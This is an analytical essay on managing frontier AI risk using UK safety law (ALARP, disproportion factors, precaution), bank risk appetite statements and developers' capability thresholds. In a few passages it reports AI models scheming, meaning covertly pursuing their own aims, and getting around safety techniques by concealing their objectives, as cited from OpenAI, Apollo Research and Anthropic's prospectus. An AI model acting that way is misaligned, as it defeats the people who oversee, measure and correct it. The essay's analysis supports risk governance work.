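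The individual limits offer little protection against harm that could fall on anyone. If an AI-assisted attack killed 1,000 people at random in Britain every year, each of the roughly 70 million inhabitants would face an annual risk of 1 in 70,000, comfortably inside the tolerable region. Such attacks would breach only the limit on accidents with many deaths. That limit applies to one site at a time, which makes sense for chemical plants with different neighbours. But ten AI developers whose models each carried a 1 in 5,000 chance of such an attack would expose the same public to a total chance of about 1 in 500.

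HSE's planning advice distinguishes between new and existing housing, and this distinction may transfer better to AI. HSE advises against most new housing near a hazardous plant if a typical resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a limit ten times stricter than the general ceiling for the public. The limit is stricter because refusing permission costs relatively little, whereas protecting existing houses is expensive. By the same reasoning, a developer could apply a stricter limit to a model it has not yet released than to one that hospitals and businesses already depend on.

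### Good practice comes before calculation

In most cases nobody carries out Asquith's computation. HSE starts by expecting a firm to follow recognised good practice, whatever the risk estimates show. It assumes that whoever formally adopted the practice balanced cost and risk correctly at the time, and that the practice is still up to date. Recognised sources include legislation, approved codes, government guidance and the publications of standards bodies and trade associations. For example, if good practice requires a guard on a machine, the firm must fit one however briefly anyone uses the machine.

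Calculation is for cases where good practice is missing, outdated or a poor fit. A firm that wants to depart from good practice has to show that its own measures control the risk at least as well. The engineering firm Arup reviewed railway practice in *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), written for the Office of Rail and Road, which regulates the railways, and Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track. Arup heard that Network Rail rarely uses quantitative cost-benefit analysis to test what is reasonably practicable, with level crossings as the main exception.

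Good practice can also leave out a hazard. One of Arup's cases concerned a footpath crossing at Tibberton, in Worcestershire, where a train killed a pedestrian in fog. Network Rail's procedure for that type of crossing had taken no account of fog, even though fog is common and British railways had nearly two centuries of experience by then. After the accident, Network Rail wrote new guidance and built a tool for analysing fog data so that future assessors would consider the hazard.

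### Gross disproportion in figures

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a firm adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. ALARP reverses the presumption, so the firm must adopt the measure unless the costs are grossly disproportionate. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline operators' draft summary of HSE's views, puts this as a formula. A firm may refuse a safeguard if

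cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

No court has fixed the factor, and HSE says it has no algorithm for calculating it. Its nuclear inspectors start from the figures HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry in 1987, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Arup collected other factors, including 3 on two British railways, 3 to 8 on a Canadian one and 1 to 100 at an energy company that raises the factor with the danger to the individual. The figures vary on the principle that a larger risk justifies spending more for the same safety benefit.

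HSE also restricts what counts as a cost. A firm must subtract any savings the safeguard brings, such as less damage to property, and may not count the price of a deluxe version if a standard one would do. It also may not argue that it can't afford the measure, so a struggling AI start-up would have to meet the same test as the richest laboratory.

Calculating the benefit requires a money value for preventing a death. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million. This meant that an average person would pay about £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, not that a particular person's life was worth £1 million. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 for each fatal injury at 2025 prices. That figure also includes lost output and health care, and £1,694,000 of it is the human cost. For an example, £2 million is close enough.

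Suppose an AI developer can add a safeguard that halves the yearly chance of an event that would kill 1,000 people. Call the chance before the safeguard p. With a disproportion factor of 10, the most that the developer can have to spend each year is

(p ÷ 2) × 1,000 × £2 million × 10 = p × £10 billion

| Yearly chance before the safeguard | Expected deaths averted each year | Value of the benefit | Spending required, up to |
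|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | £10 million | £100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | £100,000 | £1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | £1,000 | £10,000 |

Using HSE's exact figure would raise every amount by 13 per cent, which matters little when the amounts vary by a factor of 10,000 depending on the chance. If the safeguard costs £5 million a year, the developer must buy it if the chance is above 1 in 2,000 and may refuse it if the chance is lower. A developer that knows only that the chance is between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million cannot tell whether it must buy the safeguard. The test still settles the extreme cases, since anywhere in that range the developer must buy a safeguard costing £5,000 and may refuse one costing £500 million. Many of the safeguards that people argue about will probably cost something between these amounts.

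The position is somewhat worse than the table suggests. HSE's rule of thumb would lower the factor to 2 for a small public risk, which cuts the bottom figure to £2,000. At 1 in 100, the system would be in the unacceptable region, because its chance of killing 50 or more people would be far above the limit of 1 in 5,000. Halving that chance would still leave it there. At 1 in 10,000, the system passes the limit as written but would fail one that shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, since that limit would be 1 in 100,000 for an event killing 1,000. The developer therefore doesn't know which region the system is in or how much to spend.

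One option is to average over the range. If the developer gives equal weight to the three chances in the table, the ceiling on spending is about £34 million. If it gives 1 in 100 a weight of only 1 per cent and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the ceiling drops to £1.5 million. The result depends almost entirely on the weight given to 1 in 100, and experts disagree about that weight under deep uncertainty.

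A lawyer might object that the Edwards test does decide the case, because the burden of proof falls on the developer. If the developer cannot show that the chance is below 1 in 2,000, it cannot show that £5 million is grossly disproportionate, and it must buy the safeguard. This is the best argument for using ALARP when capabilities are unknown, and it counters the habit of treating an unmeasured risk as zero. But the dispute then becomes about how high the chance could be. If someone suggests a chance of 1 in 10, the ceiling rises from £100 million to £1 billion. To lower it, the developer would need an upper bound on what its model can do, which is what testing is worst at providing.

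### HSE's procedure when the chance is unknown

HSE allowed for cases where firms cannot estimate a probability. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* distinguishes uncertainty, where people know which factors matter but cannot describe the likelihood or the effects precisely, from ignorance, where they are unaware of some of the factors. Under uncertainty, it advises assessors to pay less attention to the likelihood as it becomes harder to estimate, and eventually to assume that the event will happen. As the consequences become harder to describe, it advises them to assign "putative" ones, which are assumed for the purpose of the assessment.

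The assessor writes credible scenarios, which range from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one, depending on how much is uncertain. In HSE's example, the assessor assumes that a chemical that might cause cancer does cause it, so the chemical falls under very strict controls. HSE does not treat an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it allows that a long and thorough search that finds nothing may be some evidence. It also builds in safety factors where data are poor and compares new hazards with similar old ones.

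Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to act. HSE invokes it when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur and the uncertainty is too great for the normal assessment to continue. The good reason can be empirical evidence or a plausible account of how the harm would come about. As uncertainty grows, HSE shifts towards stricter measures, particularly if the harm would be irreversible, and it considers a ban where the benefits can't justify the risk.

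Assuming the worst when evidence is inconclusive helps most with a dangerous ability that a developer suspects but has not found. If tests cannot settle whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer assumes that it could and protects it accordingly. The developer does not have to invent a probability, and an inconclusive test no longer counts as a clean result. The procedure also works fairly well for a known ability whose effects are uncertain, because the developer can plan for effects near the bad end of the range.

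Assuming the worst is less help in deciding when to stop adding safeguards. In the example above, assuming that the event will happen means setting p to 1, and the developer would have to spend up to £10 billion a year on a safeguard that halves the chance. Nearly every proposed safeguard would pass, so comparing cost and risk would no longer separate good ones from poor ones. The same assumption puts the system in the unacceptable region, where HSE would rule it out. With the suspected carcinogen, the assumption leads to a known set of controls that factories can apply and inspectors can check. Many AI hazards have no equivalent set, so the developer cannot work out from the assumption which measures would be enough.

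Much also depends on who writes the scenarios. HSE says that their narrowness need not be a serious limitation if the assessor chooses them carefully to reflect what could really happen. When a model's abilities are unclear, one assessor may consider an attack that kills 1,000 people credible, while another may consider nothing worse than ten deaths credible. The assessors then disagree about what is credible instead of how probable it is, with similarly little evidence to settle the question.

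The procedure offers almost no help with an ability that nobody has imagined, because precaution requires a plausible account of the harm. Against ignorance, HSE recommends consulting many disciplines and being as open as possible, so that outsiders can spot what the assessors missed. It reported spending about a quarter of its own resources on research and intelligence about risks. The legal duty is narrower still, since HSE does not normally expect firms to consider hazards that aren't "reasonably foreseeable". It makes an exception for unlikely events with enormous consequences, such as an earthquake at a major chemical site, but this covers only events that someone has already thought of.

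Surprises of some kind are arguably foreseeable, because earlier models had abilities that their makers had not expected. That would justify general precautions, such as releasing a model to a few users first and watching what they do with it. But developers can't use the Edwards test to decide how much to spend on these precautions, because nobody can estimate how much harm they would prevent.

### A proposal to use ALARP for frontier AI

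Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, recommend ALARP as part of a broader attempt to bring methods from older industries into AI safety. They start from a problem with multiplying probability by severity. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, they write, the severity would appear to be infinite. ALARP is supposed to ease this problem by letting the person who owns the risk release the model once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

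ALARP doesn't solve this problem. If the harm is infinite, any safeguard that makes it even slightly less likely has infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate. The developer would have to adopt every such safeguard, including not releasing the model. Putting a finite value on the catastrophe only makes the problem milder. The deaths of eight billion people at £2 million each come to £16 quadrillion. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £160 million a year on a safeguard that lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, and no test could show whether the safeguard had achieved such a reduction.

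The proposal also gives the risk owner more freedom than British law does. A mine owner that considers a safeguard disproportionate has to convince HSE and, if necessary, a court. Behrens and Özcan note that other dangerous industries generally have a government agency that defines acceptable risk and operators that must prove they meet the standard, while AI developers mostly govern themselves. If nobody checks a developer's reasoning when it applies ALARP, the burden of proof has little force. Behrens and Özcan expand ALARP as "as low as reasonably possible" and describe it as the lowest level that is economically and technically feasible. The test in Edwards is less demanding, because it lets a firm leave out a feasible safeguard if the cost is grossly disproportionate.

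The proposal is stronger on timing. Feakins and colleagues criticise developers for arguing that a model is safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They want developers to address hazards from before training until the model is retired, removing each one where possible and otherwise reducing it.

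The result of an ALARP test depends on when it is done. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may cost little before the training run, but afterwards the developer might have to retrain the whole model. HSE normally judges a further safeguard against the firm's present situation, so a developer that waited until release could reject a safeguard as impracticable because of costs its own delay had created. An ALARP rule for AI would need to prevent this, most simply by requiring the first assessment before training begins.

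OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that a training method could reduce the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the remainder may be an example of residual risk that the developer accepts. Under ALARP, a tenfold improvement would not by itself justify accepting the remainder. The developer would have to ask whether another measure could reduce it further at a cost that was not grossly disproportionate, and would need to know how much harm the remaining scheming could do.

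### The lack of settled good practice

British inspectors can usually avoid the calculation because an industry has agreed methods for controlling its hazards, but AI has few such methods. Feakins and colleagues count the absence of established standards among the most significant challenges for their proposal. Ziosi and colleagues find that some emerging safety practices in frontier AI depart from established risk management or may even undermine it. Without good practice to follow, a developer has to reason from first principles, which requires multiplying by a probability the developer doesn't have.

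When a hazard is new, HSE first looks for good practice in comparable circumstances and adapts it, and only then weighs other options. British rules from 2000 on genetically modified micro-organisms required laboratories to follow good microbiological practice and to keep it in step with advancing knowledge. The regulator enforced this standard while the field was still developing. But laboratories already had accepted principles for handling microbes, 14 of which the regulations list. AI developers can similarly borrow from computer security, for example to protect a model from theft, but they have much less to borrow for controlling what the model itself may do.

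Developers' own practices could fill part of the gap. If one company runs a safeguard on a comparable model, its competitors will struggle to argue that the safeguard is impracticable, so each improvement could raise the standard for everyone. But common practice could be mistaken for good practice. HSE, as quoted by Arup, defines good practice as standards that it has "judged and recognised as satisfying the law". A practice shared by five competing companies has not been through that process, and may only show what they could all do without delaying a release.

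Even settled practice wouldn't guarantee that the test is applied consistently. The railway industry has long experience and a specialist regulator, yet in its summary of the railway reviews, ORR found a "lack of consistency in how reasonable practicability is tested". An AI regulator should expect at least as much inconsistency in its first years.

### Whether the activity should go ahead at all

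Another objection is that applying ALARP means working out how to carry out an activity safely while assuming that it should go ahead. HSE's own conduct supports this well. When it examined nuclear power stations, it considered what safeguards they should have and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. Similarly, it thinks the political system should settle disputes over whether to build new airports, while HSE looks after safety.

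ALARP can lead to a refusal, so the objection is too strong if it means otherwise. HSE's preferred order of measures begins with avoiding the hazard. HSE also states that the availability of safeguards does not entitle anyone to pursue an activity, particularly when estimates of the risk are very uncertain. It would not have licensed the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, in which a loss of cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction. British regulations of 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was so hard to control. HSE can also treat a risk as unacceptable because society doubts that anyone should take it, even if experts consider the controls adequate.

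HSE itself says, though, that outright bans are rare, and these examples all depend on knowledge that AI developers often lack. Engineers understood why the Chernobyl design was unstable, and doctors knew what 2-naphthylamine did to people. A ban based on public concern requires democratic institutions that have considered the question. For most AI models, no legislature has done so, and the company that assesses the safeguards also decides whether the benefits justify a release.

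That company may argue that holding back would only send its customers to a less careful rival. HSE faced a similar argument about trains. Higher fares might push some passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, but a railway operator need not consider this when judging what is reasonably practicable, because it can neither control nor predict what those passengers will do. HSE thought this was a question for the government. An AI developer that followed the same rule would consider only the risk from its own model in the ALARP assessment. It could still use the argument about rivals, but it would have to do so openly, in a separate decision about whether to release the model.

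## Risk appetite statements approved by a board

ALARP largely does not address whether an activity should go ahead at all. In a company, the board of directors usually decides that. The board can settle part of the question in advance with a risk appetite statement, so that managers can make decisions within its limits without asking the board each time.

### How a board turns appetite into limits

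The practice is most developed in banking. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) describe what regulators expect, above all from banks large enough to endanger the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, wrote them after the crisis of 2008. They rest on four quantities:

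- **Risk capacity** is the most risk a bank can take with its present resources before it breaches capital rules or its obligations to depositors and others.
- **Risk appetite** is the total risk the bank is willing to take, which must lie within its capacity.
- **Risk limits** divide the appetite among business lines and types of risk.
- **Risk profile** is the risk the bank is running at a given moment.

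Suppose a bank could lose £10 billion before breaching its capital rules, and its board is willing to lose £4 billion in a severe recession. The board allots £2.5 billion of the £4 billion to mortgages, £1 billion to trading and £0.5 billion to everything else. If a stress test, which estimates losses in a bad scenario, shows that trading could lose £1.2 billion, the trading desk is over its limit and the head of trading must report the breach. If the breach could push the whole bank's losses past £4 billion, the chief risk officer must promptly report it to the chief executive and the board. The FSB also expects banks to have a policy for telling their supervisor about serious breaches.

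The FSB avoids the word "tolerance" because different authors mean different things by it. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), written for COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing bodies, uses the word for the variation a company will accept around a specific objective. In one example, a maker of wood products aims for one flaw per 1,000 board feet, but staff may accept 1.5 if cheaper materials save at least 10 per cent.

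The UK Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) distinguished an organisation's optimal position, the level of risk at which it aims to operate, from its tolerable position, the level at which it is willing to operate. Managers were to use indicators to spot a risk moving towards the edge of the tolerable range. Officials who went outside the appetite had to record their justification and evidence, and might need a formal direction from a minister. If the exception was likely to last, the organisation was advised to consider restating its appetite. The note is no longer official guidance. The update history of HM Treasury's *Orange Book*, the government's main risk manual, lists it among documents deleted as out of date, and govukdiff (2026), which tracks changes to government web pages, dates the deletion to 29 July 2026.

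According to the note, organisations should also specify whether their appetite applies to inherent or residual risk. A board that wants to avoid inherent risk can approve almost nothing with an uncertain outcome. If the appetite applies to residual risk instead, the board can approve uncertain ventures, but it needs assurance that safeguards will keep the risk within the stated level, which an AI developer often can't give.

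### A precise statement and an empty one

Rittenberg and Martens describe a financial company that has a precise statement about loan losses. The table compares that statement with an invented one that uses the "low appetite" wording they call vague.

| | Precise | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Loan losses should not exceed 0.25% of the loan portfolio | We have a low appetite for loan losses |
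| Measure | Losses as a share of the portfolio | None |
| Point at which managers must act | 0.28% | None |
| Review | Yearly, and when the economic outlook changes significantly | None |

The precise statement limits losses on a £10 billion portfolio to £25 million and requires managers to take significant corrective action above £28 million. A loss of £30 million is a breach that anyone can verify from the accounts. Under the empty statement, a manager who lost £30 million could point to a rival that lost £60 million and call the loss low.

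The board can enforce the precise statement because, before the losses occurred, it chose the measure, the limit and the point at which somebody has to respond. The FSB says pay should depend partly on keeping within the risk appetite, so that a trader doesn't profit from a breach. It also says supervisors should check the board's minutes for signs that directors debated the statement and did not just "rubber stamp" it.

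Rittenberg and Martens are more lenient about vague wording. They praise a health care organisation for giving safety and compliance its "lowest risk appetite" and its other objectives a marginally higher one. Managers can tell from this which objective should take priority in a conflict, but directors cannot work out how many injuries would be too many. A much better example of theirs is a health service that aims to treat critically ill patients within 15 minutes and all emergency patients within two hours, but accepts that people with less urgent needs may wait up to four hours 5 per cent of the time.

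### What supervisors found after 2008

Rittenberg and Martens partly blame the financial crisis on firms that set objectives without stating their risk appetite or identifying who was responsible for the risks. In a 2011 survey they cite, fewer than half of respondents had a formal process for developing and communicating their risk appetite. The FSB reported in October 2011 that few institutions had adopted frameworks that they and their supervisors could measure and act on. Its next review found uneven progress, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *FSB peer review report on risk governance* (2013). PwC's *Risk Appetite Framework* (2017) surveyed the industry and still found firms "markedly divergent" in how they put the frameworks into operation.

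These findings show that many firms were slow to adopt working frameworks, even under pressure from regulators. They are much weaker evidence on whether a good statement changes decisions, because none of them compares the losses of banks with and without one. Rittenberg and Martens argue that a clear appetite for mortgage-backed investments would have led boards to ask what would happen if many mortgages failed together. That is plausible, but a bank whose model assumed that mortgages fail independently would have calculated a small risk and reported that it was well within its limit. The FSB wants stress tests for this reason, though they help only if somebody thinks of the right scenario.

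### An indicator needs a named risk

An AI developer can write limits for hazards it has identified. A board worried about cyberattacks, for example, can require a report when more than ten accounts a month get past the model's safeguards and obtain working attack code. It can't set such a limit for an ability nobody has thought of. No one collects data on that ability or escalates it, so the board's monthly report looks the same whether the ability is absent or unnoticed.

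A statement of "zero tolerance" covers every case, but it is hard to apply when a model's dangerous capabilities are not fully known. In an example from Rittenberg and Martens, a retailer's purchasing agents have near-zero tolerance for goods that fail its sourcing requirements. This works because an inspector can check the goods. There is no such check for catastrophic misuse of an AI model before release. Taken literally, zero tolerance for such misuse would rule out releasing any model that might have a dangerous ability. Managers will more likely take it to mean that they may not release a model with a *known* catastrophic use, and that rule is easier to satisfy the less they test.

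The FSB's scheme could help with unknown hazards because it lists growth among the quantities a bank can limit. A bank can restrict how fast a new line of business grows without knowing how it might fail, and a developer can do the same with access to a new model. The board could also track how often testers find hazards that were not on the list. If they found three last week, the list is almost certainly still incomplete.

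A board can also leave part of its total risk appetite unallocated. If it is willing to accept £50 million a year in expected harm, it might allot £30 million to listed hazards and reserve £20 million for unlisted ones. This is better than treating the list as complete, but the £20 million isn't based on an estimate of the harm from unlisted hazards. The company would have no way of knowing if their expected harm were £200 million a year, ten times the reserve.

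### Harm that falls on other people

Even a perfectly measured risk appetite may cover the wrong risks. Rittenberg and Martens describe a defence contractor that staked its survival on one new vehicle. The board debated the risk and investors knew about it, so most of the people who stood to lose had some say. They also describe a company that ignored many health and safety rules because the fines cost less than compliance. They criticise it for overlooking the risk that the government would shut it down, which is a risk to the company rather than to the people the rules protect. They don't favour any particular level of risk appetite.

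A firm can lose far less than the total harm it causes. Suppose a firm with £10 billion of equity can gain £0.5 billion from an activity that has a 1 per cent chance of causing £500 billion of harm. If the harm occurs, the firm goes bankrupt and loses its £10 billion, and other people bear the remaining £490 billion.

| | The firm | Society, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | £0.5 billion | £0.5 billion |
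| Loss in a disaster | £10 billion | £500 billion |
| Expected loss, at a 1% chance | £0.1 billion | £5 billion |
| Expected result | gain of £0.4 billion | loss of £4.5 billion |
| Chance of disaster at which the activity breaks even | 5% | 0.1% |

If the chance of disaster is between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the activity is profitable for the firm but costs society more than it brings in. The firm also has too little reason to buy safeguards. Halving the chance of disaster would be worth £2.5 billion to society but only £50 million to the firm. A safeguard that cut the harm from £500 billion to £100 billion would be worth £4 billion to society but nothing to the firm, which would be bankrupt in either case.

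A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award against it. Such a party tends to take too little care and too much risk, a problem the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986.

The example leaves out some things that would make a firm more careful. Directors may care about strangers, and they would have to live with the consequences of a disaster themselves. A firm with more than £50 billion to lose would also turn down this gamble, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the amount Anthropic had on hand at $131 billion. But a larger developer may also gain more from each release, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes that developers themselves describe. The example also leaves out benefits to customers, which would have to reach £4.5 billion for society to break even.

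Very large banks present a similar problem because they can expect taxpayers to rescue them. The FSB wrote its principles as part of an effort to reduce this moral hazard, the temptation to take risks that someone else will pay for. Regulators also set capital requirements, which limit how much risk a bank can take whatever its appetite, and supervisors question the board about breaches. An AI developer that copied the risk appetite statement without the capital rules or the supervisor would leave out the parts that protect other people.

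### Insurance, liability and limits on public harm

One reply is to make the firm insure itself for the full £500 billion. A fair premium would be £5 billion a year, ten times the firm's gain, so the firm would give up the activity or make it safer. The insurance has to be compulsory, because a judgment-proof firm has little reason to pay for cover against losses it would never bear. Insurers also have to be able to offer it. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, "may have sufficient capacity" for a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also thought insurers might lack the expertise (*Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). An insurer can't calculate a fair premium for the risk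 from an ability that the developer has not found.

Stricter liability has no effect once damages exceed what the firm owns, so a possible award of £500 billion deters this firm no more than one of £10 billion. Penalties for near misses would work better because the firm can pay them. If the activity had a 20 per cent chance of producing a near miss, and the penalty were £5 billion, the expected penalty would be £1 billion, twice the gain. Someone still has to detect the near miss, which is easier when the hazard is known.

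A board could also state its appetite in terms of harm to the public, regardless of how much of that harm the company would pay for. The health service in the earlier example does something similar by measuring how long patients wait rather than what late treatment costs it in lawsuits. If the firm in the example limited expected harm to outsiders to £50 million a year, it would have to refuse an activity from which it expected to gain £0.4 billion. This seems the best form for an AI developer's appetite statement. Its weakness is that the board can raise its own limit, and will be most tempted to do so when the limit costs the company money.

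### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, contains 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic's models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Nolan reports that Anthropic also told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

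The filing describes residual risk frankly but doesn't set a criterion for accepting it. American securities law requires a company to describe the material risks to an investment, but the company can do so without estimating their probability or naming a level of risk at which it would stop. It also has a reason to list every danger, since investors may sue over one it left out, so the length of a disclosure is a poor guide to how seriously a company takes a risk. Mowshowitz found that this filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

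The prospectus also describes harm from the shareholders' side, as a prospectus is meant to. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warned that it might delay, restrict or cancel a release if a model needed more testing, and that this could weaken its competitive position. Such a delay is a risk to investors but a safeguard for everyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the document covers the harm AI could do to Anthropic's shareholders but not the harm Anthropic's products could do to other people. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but he says that its reports describe effort more than results. His proposal would fill a gap in disclosure, but the statement would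 also need to set limits on risk if it were to constrain a release.

### What NIST and the developers leave open

The best-known American guidance, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, does not supply those limits. NIST asks organisations to determine and document their risk tolerance but prescribes none, on the ground that tolerance depends on the organisation, the use and the law. As Ziosi and colleagues note, it also asks them to specify why they are building a system and who has a stake in it. NIST does say that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage those risks sufficiently. But organisations decide for themselves when such a risk is present and what counts as sufficient management. A developer with the incentives of a judgment-proof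 firm, one that could not pay in full for the harm it might cause, can decide both in its own favour.

Frontier developers' published safety policies partly serve as risk appetite statements. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers in 2025 and found that three of them, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had no published safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta defined the risk they would accept mostly in words, by describing what a model can do. xAI used numbers, including a limit of one answer in 20 to restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but did not tie them to particular threats or safeguards. None of the five policies, as the institute describes them, states the total risk that the company is willing to impose on the public. The companies' boards may have approved such a figure privately, but outsiders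 can't hold them to it without seeing it.

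## Capability thresholds set by frontier AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all base their safety policies on capability thresholds, the model abilities that trigger stronger safeguards or stop a release. Such policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

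### From a threat model to a release

The procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI model to cause severe harm, and how. In biology, the main worry is that a model could help people without specialist training make a known pathogen by guiding them through the laboratory work. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can identify a causal route to severe harm and build tests that measure the relevant ability. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that the tools available in 2021 could not have caused, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

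OpenAI's "High" threshold marks a capability that makes an existing danger significantly worse, and its "Critical" threshold marks one that creates a new kind of danger.

Testing such a threshold directly would mean helping novices make a real weapon, so OpenAI uses proxies. In biology these are mostly automated tests of knowledge and problem-solving at each stage of making a weapon. OpenAI chooses in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. To approximate what an attacker could achieve, it tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best scaffolds available. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and can ask for "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

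If the committee finds that a model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI must protect it against misuse before release and against theft during development. Staff list the ways the harm could still occur, match safeguards to each, and decide how effective each safeguard must be. At the Critical threshold, the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI had not specified these safeguards in 2025, so the framework requires it to halt development of a model that reaches Critical until it has done so.

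The last step is to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework sets no numerical standard for this. A model below the thresholds does not need the judgement. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, Google explicitly deems the risk acceptable if a model has reached none of the framework's capability levels. Whether a risk is accepted therefore depends largely on where the thresholds are set and who decides that a model has reached them.

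### Biological and chemical thresholds compared

The table compares the three developers' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's come from its 2025 framework, which it is rewriting. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. Google's are from April and also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
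|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Significant help for people with basic technical training in obtaining and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Help for actors with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm |
| Higher threshold | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the production cycle without human help | Replacing the rare specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop and use a new weapon | Help for the same actors that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
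| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | The best AI models of 2023 (higher threshold only) | A world without generative AI |
| Response at the lower threshold | Safeguards against misuse and theft | Filters on requests, access controls and protection against theft | A review of residual risk |
| Response at the higher threshold | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting the threats | A safety case and tighter security |

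OpenAI and Anthropic grade a model mainly by whom it could help and whether the weapon would be new. Google keeps the same attackers at both levels and grades by the scale of harm. A model that helped novices make a known agent capable of killing a few dozen people might therefore reach OpenAI's lower threshold without coming near Google's higher one. Google's wording comes closest of the three to a statement of risk because it refers to expected harm, but the threshold does not quantify that harm.

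A baseline fixed in the past prevents each release from making the next one look less dangerous, as would happen if developers compared new models with those already on sale. Developers can still consider rivals' models later, when they judge whether their own safeguards are good enough, and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite gave such comparisons a larger role.

OpenAI's documents also give reason to doubt that the thresholds depend closely on a particular amount of harm. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how it meets Californian and European law. This framework has its own risk tiers, and the upper two for biology repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. But it classes any single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion as severe. The *Preparedness Framework*'s bar for severe harm is tens of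 times higher in deaths and hundreds of times higher in dollars. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from a level of harm, they should have differed between the two documents.

### The cannot-rule-out rule

The *Frontier Governance Framework* also contains OpenAI's rule for accepting residual risk:

- OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because later tools and techniques may bring out more.
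- It has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had.
- In deciding whether to accept the residual risk, it considers the scale and probability of harm, the safeguards in place and a safety margin.
- If the residual risk is too high, it does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough.
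- If the residual risk is acceptable, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold.

Under this rule, a low score on some of the automated tests can help OpenAI rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI applies the safeguards to any model for which it can't rule out the threshold.

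This reverses the usual burden of proof, much as HSE does when it assumes that a suspected carcinogen causes cancer. The developer only needs to know whether the ability is likely enough to justify safeguards. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $5 million and would prevent $500 million of expected harm if the model has the ability. The safeguards are worth buying if the probability that it does is above 1 per cent. An expert who puts that probability at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 60 per cent can therefore agree to buy them.

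Requiring testers to show that a model is below a threshold produces many false alarms. Suppose the threshold is a 1 per cent success rate on some task, so that under the rule of three the testers clear a model only if it fails all 300 runs. A model with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, half the threshold, would still succeed at least once in 78 per cent of such tests, and the developer would then treat it as over the threshold.

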